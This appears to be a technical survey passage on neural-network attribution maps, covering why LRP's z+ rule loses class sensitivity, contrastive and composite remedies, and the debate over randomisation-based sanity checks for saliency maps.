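For a dog on grass, the "dog" logit is 1. LRP-0, the z+ rule, integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a black baseline all give the map (1, 0), with all the relevance on the animal. This network would get the maximum score under a training objective that rewards relevance in the marked region. But a wolf on grass also has a "dog" logit of 1 and the same map, while a dog on snow has a logit of 0.

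## Why some conserving rules ignore the later layers

If a network can tell zebras from elephants, the map for "zebra" should differ from the map for "elephant". Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested this on photographs of both animals together. They explained the classifier VGG-16 with LRP, using the z+ rule in every layer except the first. The two maps looked the same, each marking both the zebra and the elephant. On VGG-16 and two other classifiers, they also explained ten randomly chosen classes at once, and even that map was almost identical to the maps for the three most likely classes.

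Two logits of the same network share every layer except the last, where each has its own weights. If the maps for all classes look alike, those weights have had no visible effect. *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt and colleagues, explains why this happens with the z+ rule. The rule multiplies matrices that have no negative entries, and the more of them it multiplies, the less the result depends on the layers near the output.

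### Multiplying the shares

The shares at one layer form a matrix, with a column for each neuron above and a row for each neuron or pixel below. Passing relevance down a layer means multiplying by this matrix. In the two-pixel network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the z+ rule at the input (2, 1) divides h1's relevance between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2 to 1 and gives all of h2's relevance to x1. The columns are therefore (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0).

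A deeper network has one matrix per layer, and the map is their product applied to the relevance at the top:

map = Z1 · Z2 · … · Zn · r

More layers with the same matrix are easy to add. If the previous layer outputs a and b, the next one can compute ReLU(2a/3 + b) and ReLU(2a/3 − b). Inputs of 3 and 1 then give outputs of 3 and 1, and the z+ shares stay the same. The table shows the product of up to four such matrices.

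| Hidden layers | First column | Second column | Angle between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (1, 0) | 26.6° |
| 2 | (0.778, 0.222) | (0.667, 0.333) | 10.6° |
| 3 | (0.741, 0.259) | (0.778, 0.222) | 3.3° |
| 4 | (0.753, 0.247) | (0.741, 0.259) | 1.1° |

Both columns approach (3/4, 1/4), and the difference between them shrinks by a factor of three with each layer. With four hidden layers, x1 receives between 74.1 and 75.3 percent of the relevance, regardless of the logit and its weights on the top neurons.

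A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector c has rank 1. It turns every input vector into a multiple of c, so the input can affect only the size and sign of the result. Sixt and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a product approaches such a matrix. Let A1, A2, A3, … be matrices such that

- no entry is negative, no column consists entirely of zeros, and the sizes of the matrices stay below some bound;
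- the sequence has a limit, and this limit has no column of zeros and no two columns that are orthogonal (at right angles).

Then the product A1 · A2 · … · An approaches a rank-1 matrix as n grows.

The proof can be pictured by drawing the columns of the first matrix as arrows from the origin. Because their entries are not negative, the arrows all point into the same quadrant and span a cone. Each column of the next product is a sum of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. The new columns therefore span a cone no wider than the old one, and the same holds for each later multiplication. Sixt and colleagues track the cosine of the cone's widest angle, which never decreases and can't exceed 1. They show that, under the theorem's conditions, it converges to 1.

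Two neurons with orthogonal columns share no inputs, so their relevance never mixes. This happens in convolutional layers, where neurons far apart in the image take input from different pixels. With 1-by-1 windows, relevance never moves between locations, so the columns converge only within each location. Larger windows overlap, so convergence can spread across the image, but more slowly than in a dense layer, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer below.

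The theorem concerns an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. To test whether 16 layers are enough for convergence, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with sizes based on VGG-16's, treating each convolution as 1-by-1. The columns converged exponentially and were identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

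### Conservation holds while the information is lost

Under the z+ rule, conservation means that each column sums to 1. Its entries are non-negative, so a column can be read as a list of probabilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) derived the same rule this way in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They imagine a walker that starts at an output neuron and steps down through the network, choosing each next neuron with a probability equal to its share. A pixel's score is the probability that the walker ends there. The walk is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position.

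In many Markov chains, including the two-pixel network, the effect of the starting position disappears over time. A walker at h1 moves to x1 with probability 2/3, and a walker at h2 always moves to x1, so they land in the same place with probability 2/3. From then on, they have the same chance of reaching any given position. Only the remaining 1/3 can preserve a difference between them, so the difference between the columns in the table shrinks by a factor of three per layer.

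During this process, the scores at every layer sum exactly to the logit, just as the probabilities of the walker's possible positions always sum to 1. This guarantees that the walker arrives somewhere, but not that the map shows where it came from, which is what a reader needs to know.

A second logit shows what this means for classes. Alongside f = h1 − h2, let

g = 2·h1 − 5·h2

At (2, 1), f is 2 and g is 6 − 5 = 1. Since h2 lowers both logits, the z+ rule passes all the relevance to h1 for both. The map is (1.33, 0.67) for f and (0.67, 0.33) for g. Software usually rescales maps before drawing them, which makes these two identical. Gradient×input gives (0, 2) for f and (−6, 7) for g, so small changes in x1 have no effect on f, but x1 makes a large negative contribution to g.

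In this example the maps coincide after a single hidden layer because the rule discards h2. A logit to which h2 contributed positively would get a somewhat different map, but that difference shrinks with more hidden layers.

### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested three networks on 200 images: a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and two much larger ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs. One experiment compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class. The two maps' structural similarity was very close to 1, a perfect match, for the methods their analysis identified as converging, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one VGG-16 image, they rescaled the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference, a measure of its size,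 was 0.000371.

Their other main measurement, cosine similarity convergence, shows where in the network the information disappears. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, passed these down by the method's usual rule, and repeated the process with different random numbers. At each layer below, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two results. A value of 1 means the results point in the same direction, so only their size depends on the starting numbers. They used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, which gave 1,000 such paths.

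All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so the problem is not confined to very deep networks.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine similarity separately at each location in the image. A similarity of 1 means that relevance is divided in a fixed way among the neurons at that location, but the total could still differ between locations. The comparison of whole maps is therefore better evidence that the z+ rule cannot distinguish classes.

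They suggest three reasons why so few people had noticed that these rules ignore the later layers. Without a correct map for comparison, people can easily blame the network for an odd map. The standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a map that marks every object looks right. Some tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, may need only simple local features, for which the later layers matter less.

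### Why LRP-0 and DeepLIFT escape

LRP-0 conserves relevance as strictly as the z+ rule does, so conservation alone does not cause convergence. Unlike the z+ rule, LRP-0 allows negative shares. In the table below, every column for the two-pixel network sums to 1. The column for h1 is (0.67, 0.33) under every rule, and the rules differ only in the column for h2.

| Rule | Column for h2 | Difference between the columns after each further layer |
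| --- | --- | --- |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | shrinks to 1/3 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (1.33, −0.33) | shrinks to 2/3 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | (1.67, −0.67) | stays the same |
| LRP-0 | (2, −1) | grows to 4/3 |

A column with a negative entry can lie outside the cone, so the columns need not converge. Under LRP-0 they diverge. With four hidden layers, LRP-0 gives (5.8, −3.8) for f and (17.1, −16.1) for g, although the logits are still only 2 and 1. The maps are clearly different, but they consist mostly of large scores that cancel. LRP-0 maps of real deep networks are similarly noisy. The exact balance at γ = 0.25 is specific to these weights, but the table shows that increasing γ makes the map less noisy and less dependent on the class.

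Including some negative shares does not always prevent convergence. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 has them, and it still converged in Sixt and colleagues' measurements. Raising α to 5 and β to 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier.

The version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues tested keeps separate positive and negative scores for each neuron. A negative weight turns a positive score in one layer into a negative score in the layer below, and vice versa, so the two kinds of score keep influencing each other. To test whether this exchange kept DeepLIFT from converging, Sixt and colleagues removed it by passing positive scores only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative weights. Each kind of score then had its own chain of matrices, to which the theorem applies (the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries).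 The altered method converged about as fast as the z+ rule. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the change removed only the exchange.

PatternNet, which Kindermans and colleagues designed to recover the signal in an image, also converges. Its patterns tend to point in the direction a layer's inputs vary most, so successive layers reinforce that direction. Sixt and colleagues note that convergence may even be desirable if the aim is to find the signal. For PatternAttribution, they observed convergence but could not prove that it must occur.

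### Two rival explanations

Gu and colleagues had attributed this to which neurons are active. Relevance can reach only active neurons and the winners of max-pooling, which are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. The logits f and g are a counterexample, because both use the same two active neurons, yet gradient×input gives them different maps. The set of active neurons limits where relevance can go but does not determine how much reaches each pixel.

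Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, challenge the matrix explanation because it does not cover guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation is not a product of non-negative matrices, but its maps look much like those of the z+ rule. Zheng and colleagues argue that all these methods filter out terms that pull the map away from the input, so the map comes to resemble the image, or the parts of it that activated neurons respond to.

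They tested the two theories by deleting most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers, keeping as few as 0.25 percent of the inputs to a dense layer. If the lower layers formed a rank-1 matrix, changes above them could affect only the map's scale and sign. But the maps lost much of their content. This shows that convergence over the whole image is incomplete in VGG-16, which is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' own caveat about convolutional layers. The result is weaker evidence against the theorem, because with so few connections left, relevance probably enters the convolutional layers at only a few locations, and their small windows cannot spread it over the rest of the image.

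### Composite rules

Using different rules at different depths can restore class sensitivity. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, described the combination that LRP users had settled on and measured its effect. This combination resembles the one Samek and colleagues advise, with LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. At the input it often uses the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values or weights.

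On a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, the z+ rule, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution marked much the same areas for both classes. LRP-0 did too, and its maps were also very noisy. The composite maps separated the dog from the cat.

A larger comparison measured the fraction of a map's positive relevance that fell inside a box drawn around the object. It used about 10,000 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, many of which show several kinds of object, and 50,000 from ImageNet, each labelled with one. "Small objects" are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

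| Map | VOC, all objects | VOC, small objects | ImageNet, all objects | ImageNet, small objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| LRP-0 | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| z+ rule | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Same score for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

The z+ rule scores higher than LRP-0 on ImageNet but lower on VOC. Class insensitivity would produce this pattern, because a map that marks every object is penalised only when the other objects belong to other classes. However, the experiments used a different network for each dataset, which could also explain the pattern. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's weak result on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16.

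Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composite maps better represent the model's reasoning. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe composites as empirically more faithful than any single rule. But the share of relevance inside an object's bounding box measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background. This supports their assumption that the network relies on the object on average, but it would not catch a particular class that the network recognises by a source tag.

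In the two-pixel network, a composite that uses LRP-0 at the output and the z+ rule below it gives clearly different maps for f and g with one hidden layer, but loses most of the difference with four. LRP-0 assigns relevance of 3 to h1 and −1 to h2 for f, and 6 and −5 for g. With one hidden layer, the z+ rule then gives pixel maps of (1, 1) for f and (−1, 2) for g. With four, the maps are (1.52, 0.48) and (0.81, 0.19), so x1 gets 76 percent of the relevance for f and 81 percent for g.

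Sixt and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. On VGG-16, the composite did not converge in the dense layers but began to converge as soon as it switched to LRP-αβ. The dense layers could make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, as in the dog and cat picture, without changing which details stood out within a region. ResNet-50 largely lacked even this coarse control. It has only one dense layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few 3-by-3 windows are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

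### Subtracting one map from another

Another remedy is to subtract a map for everything that is not the class. In contrastive excitation backpropagation, Zhang and colleagues construct an imaginary output "non-elephant" for the class "elephant" by reversing the signs of the final layer's weights. They subtract its shares from those of "elephant", pass the difference down by the z+ rule, and keep only the positive scores.

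One test of the maps, the pointing game, counts how often a map's highest score lies on the named object. On the harder VOC images, where the object is small and something else is also present, subtraction raised accuracy from 60.4 to 72.3 percent for the classifier GoogLeNet. On similar images from COCO, another collection, accuracy rose from 37.1 to 48.3 percent. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet picture, subtraction raised the error rate from 38.7 to 57.0 percent, because the contrastive map usually marks only the part of the object that best distinguishes it.

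Gu and colleagues' contrastive LRP computes two complete maps and subtracts them:

R_contrastive = max(0, R_class − R_other)

R_other comes from either reversing the signs of the final weights or sharing the same logit equally among all the other classes. R_other and the target class's map both sum to the logit, so their difference sums to zero before the negative scores are removed, and the resulting map no longer conserves relevance.

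Subtracting one map from another cannot recover a distinction that is missing from both. If f and g are the only two classes, the z+ rule divides a relevance of 2 into (1.33, 0.67) for either of them, so the contrastive map for f is blank. Reversing the signs works better, since the map for f becomes (0, 0.67), which correctly singles out x2. But the map for g becomes (0, 0.33), which is the same map at half the brightness.

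Gu and colleagues tested maps by replacing a small patch around the highest-scoring pixel and measuring how much VGG-16's output for the class fell. It fell by 0.371 with ordinary LRP, by 0.384 or 0.391 with the two contrastive versions, and by 0.448 with guided backpropagation, which they consider insensitive to class. A large drop in this test is therefore little evidence that a map is specific to its class.

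Subtraction can also remove too much. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example where a neuron supports the target class and two other classes. The penalties from the other two reduce its relevance to zero, and the map marks the wrong input. Sixt and colleagues object that neither contrastive method changes how relevance moves through the layers below. They expect that adding more dense layers would make contrastive excitation backpropagation insensitive to class again.

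### What LRP users do now

Using the z+ rule throughout a network was once standard. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) still listed it as an alternative default for image classifiers, with the advantages of having no settings to adjust and giving only positive scores. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) instead combined LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and the zᴮ rule at the input.

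Zennit, a widely used LRP library, includes ready-made composites. According to its documentation, *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, most of them apply LRP-ε to dense layers. For convolutional layers, they use the z+ rule, LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, or LRP-γ with γ = 0.25. Sixt and colleagues saw convergence begin at the convolutional layers with the first two combinations. They did not test LRP-γ, so how much class information it preserves in a deep network remains an open question. Zennit still offers excitation backpropagation, which applies the z+ rule to every layer with weights. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends that users justify the rule they choose for each layer, which is sensible because the choice can determine whether the map depends on the class at all.

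Class sensitivity can also vary with the network and the layer that supplies the map. *CASE* (2025) retrained DenseNet-201, another image classifier, from five random starting points and tested several saliency methods on it. All the methods gave distinct maps for different classes when they used the final convolutional layer, but the results were less consistent with a different layer.

The library LXT offers a version of LRP for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models. This version reduces to gradient×input with modified gradients, which brings back the noise that the z+ rule suppressed. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* warns that this makes heatmaps from vision transformers very noisy, and it supplies special rules to improve them.

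## Randomising the network to test a map

Comparing the maps for two classes varies only the weights of the last layer. A harsher check replaces the weights of many layers with random numbers, which destroys what the network learned. If the map still looks the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests, one with random weights and one with random labels. Researchers have since used the tests widely to accept or reject attribution methods, but critics have questioned how much the results prove.

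### Random weights and random labels

The weight test comes in two forms. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer that produces the logits and works down towards the pixels, randomising one more layer's weights at each step until the whole network is random. Layer-by-layer randomisation randomises the weights of a single layer and leaves the others as trained. After each step, Adebayo and colleagues recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original.

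The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot show how images relate to labels.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, randomising it in 17 stages. They ran both tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They compared maps using four measures: structural similarity, the correlation between edge directions, and Spearman's rank correlation of the scores and of their absolute values.

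The plain gradient changed in both tests and passed. So did Grad-CAM, a class activation map that weights each grid of neuron outputs by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Neither changed in the weight test, however many layers were random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

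In maps from gradient×input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a programming error. Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test on VGG-16 and confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. The bug may have affected one of the original paper's most striking examples, in which a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays and a completely random one gave almost indistinguishable maps. But in Sixt and colleagues' own run, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after they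 randomised the last layer. The corrected finding is that its maps are insensitive only to the later layers.

The z+ rule also failed in this way, for the reasons given in the previous section. Its maps kept a structural similarity close to 1 even when some of the convolutional layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how an untrained network can produce a sensible-looking map. The network slides one random 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are on. In an even stretch of sky, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces the edges in the picture, even though the filter is random.

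### What a pass and a failure prove

A map that doesn't depend on a network's weights cannot explain the network, because two networks that do entirely different things would produce the same map. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that can outline a bird without using a network.

A map that changes with the weights may still be wrong. For example, one can make a map by drawing a random score for every pixel, then adding the same amount to each score so that they sum to the logit. This map conserves relevance, and it passes the weight test because a new draw after the weights are randomised will look completely different. Yet it contains no information about the network apart from its logit. The uniform map also conserves relevance, but it fails the test because it gives the same flat picture every time once software has rescaled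 it.

To find out what a low similarity looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with maps of random numbers. All four similarity measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. A method that returned noise would therefore have got a nearly perfect result in their weight test.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" presents the tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a verdict on existing methods. For that purpose, the tests need only detect whether the weights have any effect on the map. Much of the later dispute concerns a stronger use, in which a map that changes more when the weights are randomised counts as a better map.

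### Signs and black pixels

In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo and colleagues had reported that networks with random parameters produce maps much like those of trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to develop integrated gradients, traced the result for that method on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis.

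One choice was to include the background. About 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Once the signs are removed, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which raises the correlation. Sundararajan and Taly showed this effect with lists of random positive numbers. When half of the entries were zero in both lists, the rank correlation was already above 0.8.

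The other choice was to take absolute values. As Sundararajan and Taly randomised the network, the correlation fell to zero when they kept the signs, but levelled off at about 0.4 when they took absolute values and left out the black pixels. We would expect this if the gradient had become pure noise, because the method still multiplies the gradient by the image. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424.

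A simple case shows how brightness alone produces this similarity. Suppose that one pixel is ten times as bright as another, and that their slopes are independent random numbers from the same normal distribution around zero. The darker pixel gets the larger absolute score only if its slope is more than ten times as large in magnitude, which happens about 6 percent of the time. Two random networks will therefore usually both give the brighter pixel the larger absolute score, but the sign of that score will match only half the time.

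Sundararajan and Taly also looked at the totals. As the layers became random, the logit for the original label dropped, and the sum of the scores dropped towards zero with it. Completeness guarantees that a change in the logit always changes the scores in the map. The software hides this change in the pictures by stretching every map to the same range of brightness. They claimed only that the experiment had failed to show that integrated gradients is untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. They also agreed that better visualisations were needed, since people look at the picture and not the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues' longer paper reports the correlation both ways.

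For some methods, however, keeping the signs is the wrong choice. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes turned a z+ map into its own negative, which can happen when the chain of matrices has converged. A signed correlation would then fall from 1 to −1, suggesting a large change, even though the ranking by absolute score is the same. They therefore compared the original with both the new map and its negative, and reported the higher similarity.

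### The choice of images and task

An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network that responds at all to the picture will probably respond to the digit too. The two maps may then look alike because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

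They designed tasks where a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half of the digits and trained a network on the resulting images. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs was about 77 percent accurate. In the examples they show, its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while the maps for a random network marked both pictures. The plain gradient gave the same result, so both methods passed the test.

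Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failure may come from the task, and that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods. Their evidence supports the claim about the task, but it does not rule out a fault in guided backpropagation. They compared a trained network with a fully randomised one, so the early and late layers both differed. A method that responds to the early layers and ignores the late ones would pass this comparison but fail when only the last layer is random.

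Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, varied the type of data instead. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the change in the input. For Inception, omitting the multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity between the original maps and those from randomised networks. For BERT, a language model they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, randomisation made the maps dissimilar to the originals with or without the multiplication.

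The difference arises because a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, but a reader needs one score per word. Adding up the scores for these numbers lets positive and negative values cancel, and the list has no visible outline to preserve. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used structural similarity for images and the cosine of the angle between maps for text, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable. They advise computing the map both ways to find out how much of it comes from the input.

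### Two rankings that disagree

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes the most thorough case against ranking methods by how much their maps change. Several of the researchers had introduced LRP in 2015, so they were defending their own method, but their arguments can be checked independently.

They began by ranking attribution methods in two ways on three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For one ranking, they randomised the networks from the top down and measured the structural similarity of the maps. For the other, they left the network unchanged, replaced the 30 image patches with the highest average scores, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. They averaged the results over 1,000 images.

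The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite order. Maps from the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients changed most when the network's weights were randomised, while those from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed least. In the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and the LRP versions did substantially better than the first three methods. At least one of the tests must therefore measure something other than the quality of the map. Binder and colleagues offer two explanations, one about how the weight test measures similarity and one about what random weights do to a network.

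### Why noise gets the best score

Structural similarity compares two maps, A and B, one small patch at a time. For each patch it computes

SSIM = (2·μA·μB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) × (2·σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

Here μA and μB are the two maps' average scores in the patch, σA² and σB² are the variances of the scores, and σAB is their covariance, which is large when the maps rise and fall together. C1 and C2 are small constants that depend on the range of the scores.

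The left-hand fraction compares the patches' averages, and the right-hand fraction compares their patterns. Suppose the averages are equal, both variances are 0.04, and C2 is 0.0009, a usual value for scores between 0 and 1. If the patches are identical, the covariance is also 0.04 and the similarity is 1. If the covariance is half as large, the similarity is 0.51. If it is zero, the similarity is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01.

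Binder and colleagues proved that, for given averages and variances, two maps have the lowest possible absolute structural similarity when their covariance is zero, as long as negative covariances are excluded. Maps of independent random numbers have an expected covariance of zero, so noise does as well in the test as any method can. Even if negative covariances are allowed, noise still scores very close to zero, so the practical conclusion is the same. Binder and colleagues also proved similar results for Spearman's correlation and for the mean squared difference between rescaled maps, so replacing structural similarity with either of these does not solve the problem.

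The gradient of a deep ReLU network varies from pixel to pixel much like noise. A low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation may therefore mean that the map responded to the new weights or that it was noisy to begin with, and the similarity alone is not enough to tell which. Gradient×input has the same noise, while integrated gradients has less of it because it averages gradients.

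### What random upper layers leave in place

Top-down randomisation leaves the lower layers as trained until the last steps. Write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part that keeps its trained weights and g is the random part above it. If φ does not respond to a pixel, nothing that g does can make the logit respond to it. A faithful map should then give the pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. If the two-pixel network had a third pixel that neither h1 nor h2 used, its correct score would be zero for any weights above h1 and h2. Two faithful maps will agree on all such pixels, and only an unfaithful method could make them disagree.

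To look for this effect in a real network, Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's weights up to layer 12 and randomised those above it, five times. They used LRP to explain the logits "tench", "golf ball" and "church" for one photograph each. The outline of the fish, the ball and the flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while the surface of a lake, the grass and bare skin stayed unimportant. When they explained the total activity at layer 12 instead of a logit, the lake and the grass already had little relevance.

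The logical argument is sound, but it applies strictly only to pixels that φ ignores completely. VGG-16 probably responds a little to the lake as well, and random upper layers could amplify that response. Binder and colleagues argue separately that this is unlikely. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. A neuron in the next layer takes input from both through random, normally distributed weights centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3 percent. If there are ten times as many weak neurons as strong ones, that chance is at most about 10 percent. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, although the proof covers only a single neuron.

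Conservation also gives both maps a positive total if the logit is positive before and after randomisation. This can raise their structural similarity, which takes the averages into account, but it has no direct effect on their rank correlation.

ResNets contain skip connections, which copy the input of a group of layers and add it to the group's output, so part of the calculation bypasses any random weights in the group. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values. When they randomised one late convolutional layer, the LRP map for the correct class barely changed. They split this map into the relevance that passed through the skip connection and the relevance that passed through the random layer. The skip connection's part was larger and stayed almost the same, while the other part changed considerably.

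The map correctly stayed similar here, because the network's output had stayed similar. However, this experiment concerns the layer-by-layer form of the weight test. Cascading randomisation also replaces the weights that turn the last layer's neurons into logits, so a skip connection further down does not by itself preserve the logits.

### What remains of the case against the z+ rule

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the network's weights. They object to ranking methods by how similar their maps remain after randomisation when all of the methods respond to it. They are right about this, and their arguments remove one reason for preferring the gradient to LRP. Perhaps a faithful map should keep part of its structure when the upper layers are randomised, as a z+ map can.

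Most of the evidence against the z+ rule does not depend on random weights, though. The network kept all its trained weights when Sixt and colleagues compared maps for two classes, or replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers. Two logits share their lower layers, so their maps should agree about the lake, but they need not agree about how to divide the relevance among pixels to which those layers respond. The z+ rule divided it in the same ratio for the two-pixel network's logits f and g, although the two logits depend on the pixels in very different ways.

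The objection about noise does not help the z+ rule either, because noise can explain why the gradient gets a similarity near zero but not why the z+ rule gets one near 1. The VGG-16 experiment also does little to defend the rule, because Binder and colleagues produced the maps with a composite of LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional ones, with γ ranging from 1 down to 0.01. This composite lets through negative relevance that the z+ rule would have discarded.

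The occlusion ranking shows that guided backpropagation and LRP can find regions that matter to the prediction, but not that their maps are specific to a class, since guided backpropagation also did well in Gu and colleagues' similar test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring patches makes the images somewhat implausible, and that a different alteration would give different results.

### Repaired tests and later uses

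Binder and colleagues suggested fixes such as measuring changes only at pixels the unrandomised layers respond to, or randomising from the bottom up, which removes the trained features first. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two new versions of the weight test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined them in more detail.

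The smooth version of the test reduces noise before comparing the maps. It adds slight noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 maps, and does the same for the randomised network. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with randomisation from the bottom up, the averaged gradient maps from the original and randomised networks were much more alike than single maps were, so the gradient did worse. Results for the z+ rule and guided backpropagation hardly changed. This confirms that noise had helped the gradient, but suggests that it explained only a small part of the difference between methods. The largest difference in structural similarity between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging may not have removed all of the noise, however.

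The efficient version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complicated each map is and computes

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

where ξ is the entropy of the map's scores. To find it, one sorts the scores into bins, calculates the fraction p that falls in each bin, and adds up −p·log(p). The entropy is low if most pixels have nearly the same score and high if the scores spread evenly over many bins. Hedström and colleagues expect a completely random network to give a more complicated map, so a higher result counts as better. A method that always returns noise gains nothing, because its maps are equally complicated for both networks.

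This version has its own weakness, because entropy depends on which scores occur in the map and not on where they are. Shuffling the scores of a good map among the pixels would not change its entropy or its result, although the map would now highlight the wrong places.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version of the test to ten methods and a random map, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on photographs and a small network on images of digits and clothing. The rankings differed strongly from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved above the gradient. No method was consistently best. The random map ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) ranked below it by a small margin. Randomising the network changed every method's maps to some degree, so all passed the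 yes-or-no form of the test.

They also measured how reliable the tests were, by checking whether small disturbances to the image or the weights left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods. One of the new versions did better in every combination, but the highest score was only 0.74, and not all the differences were statistically significant.

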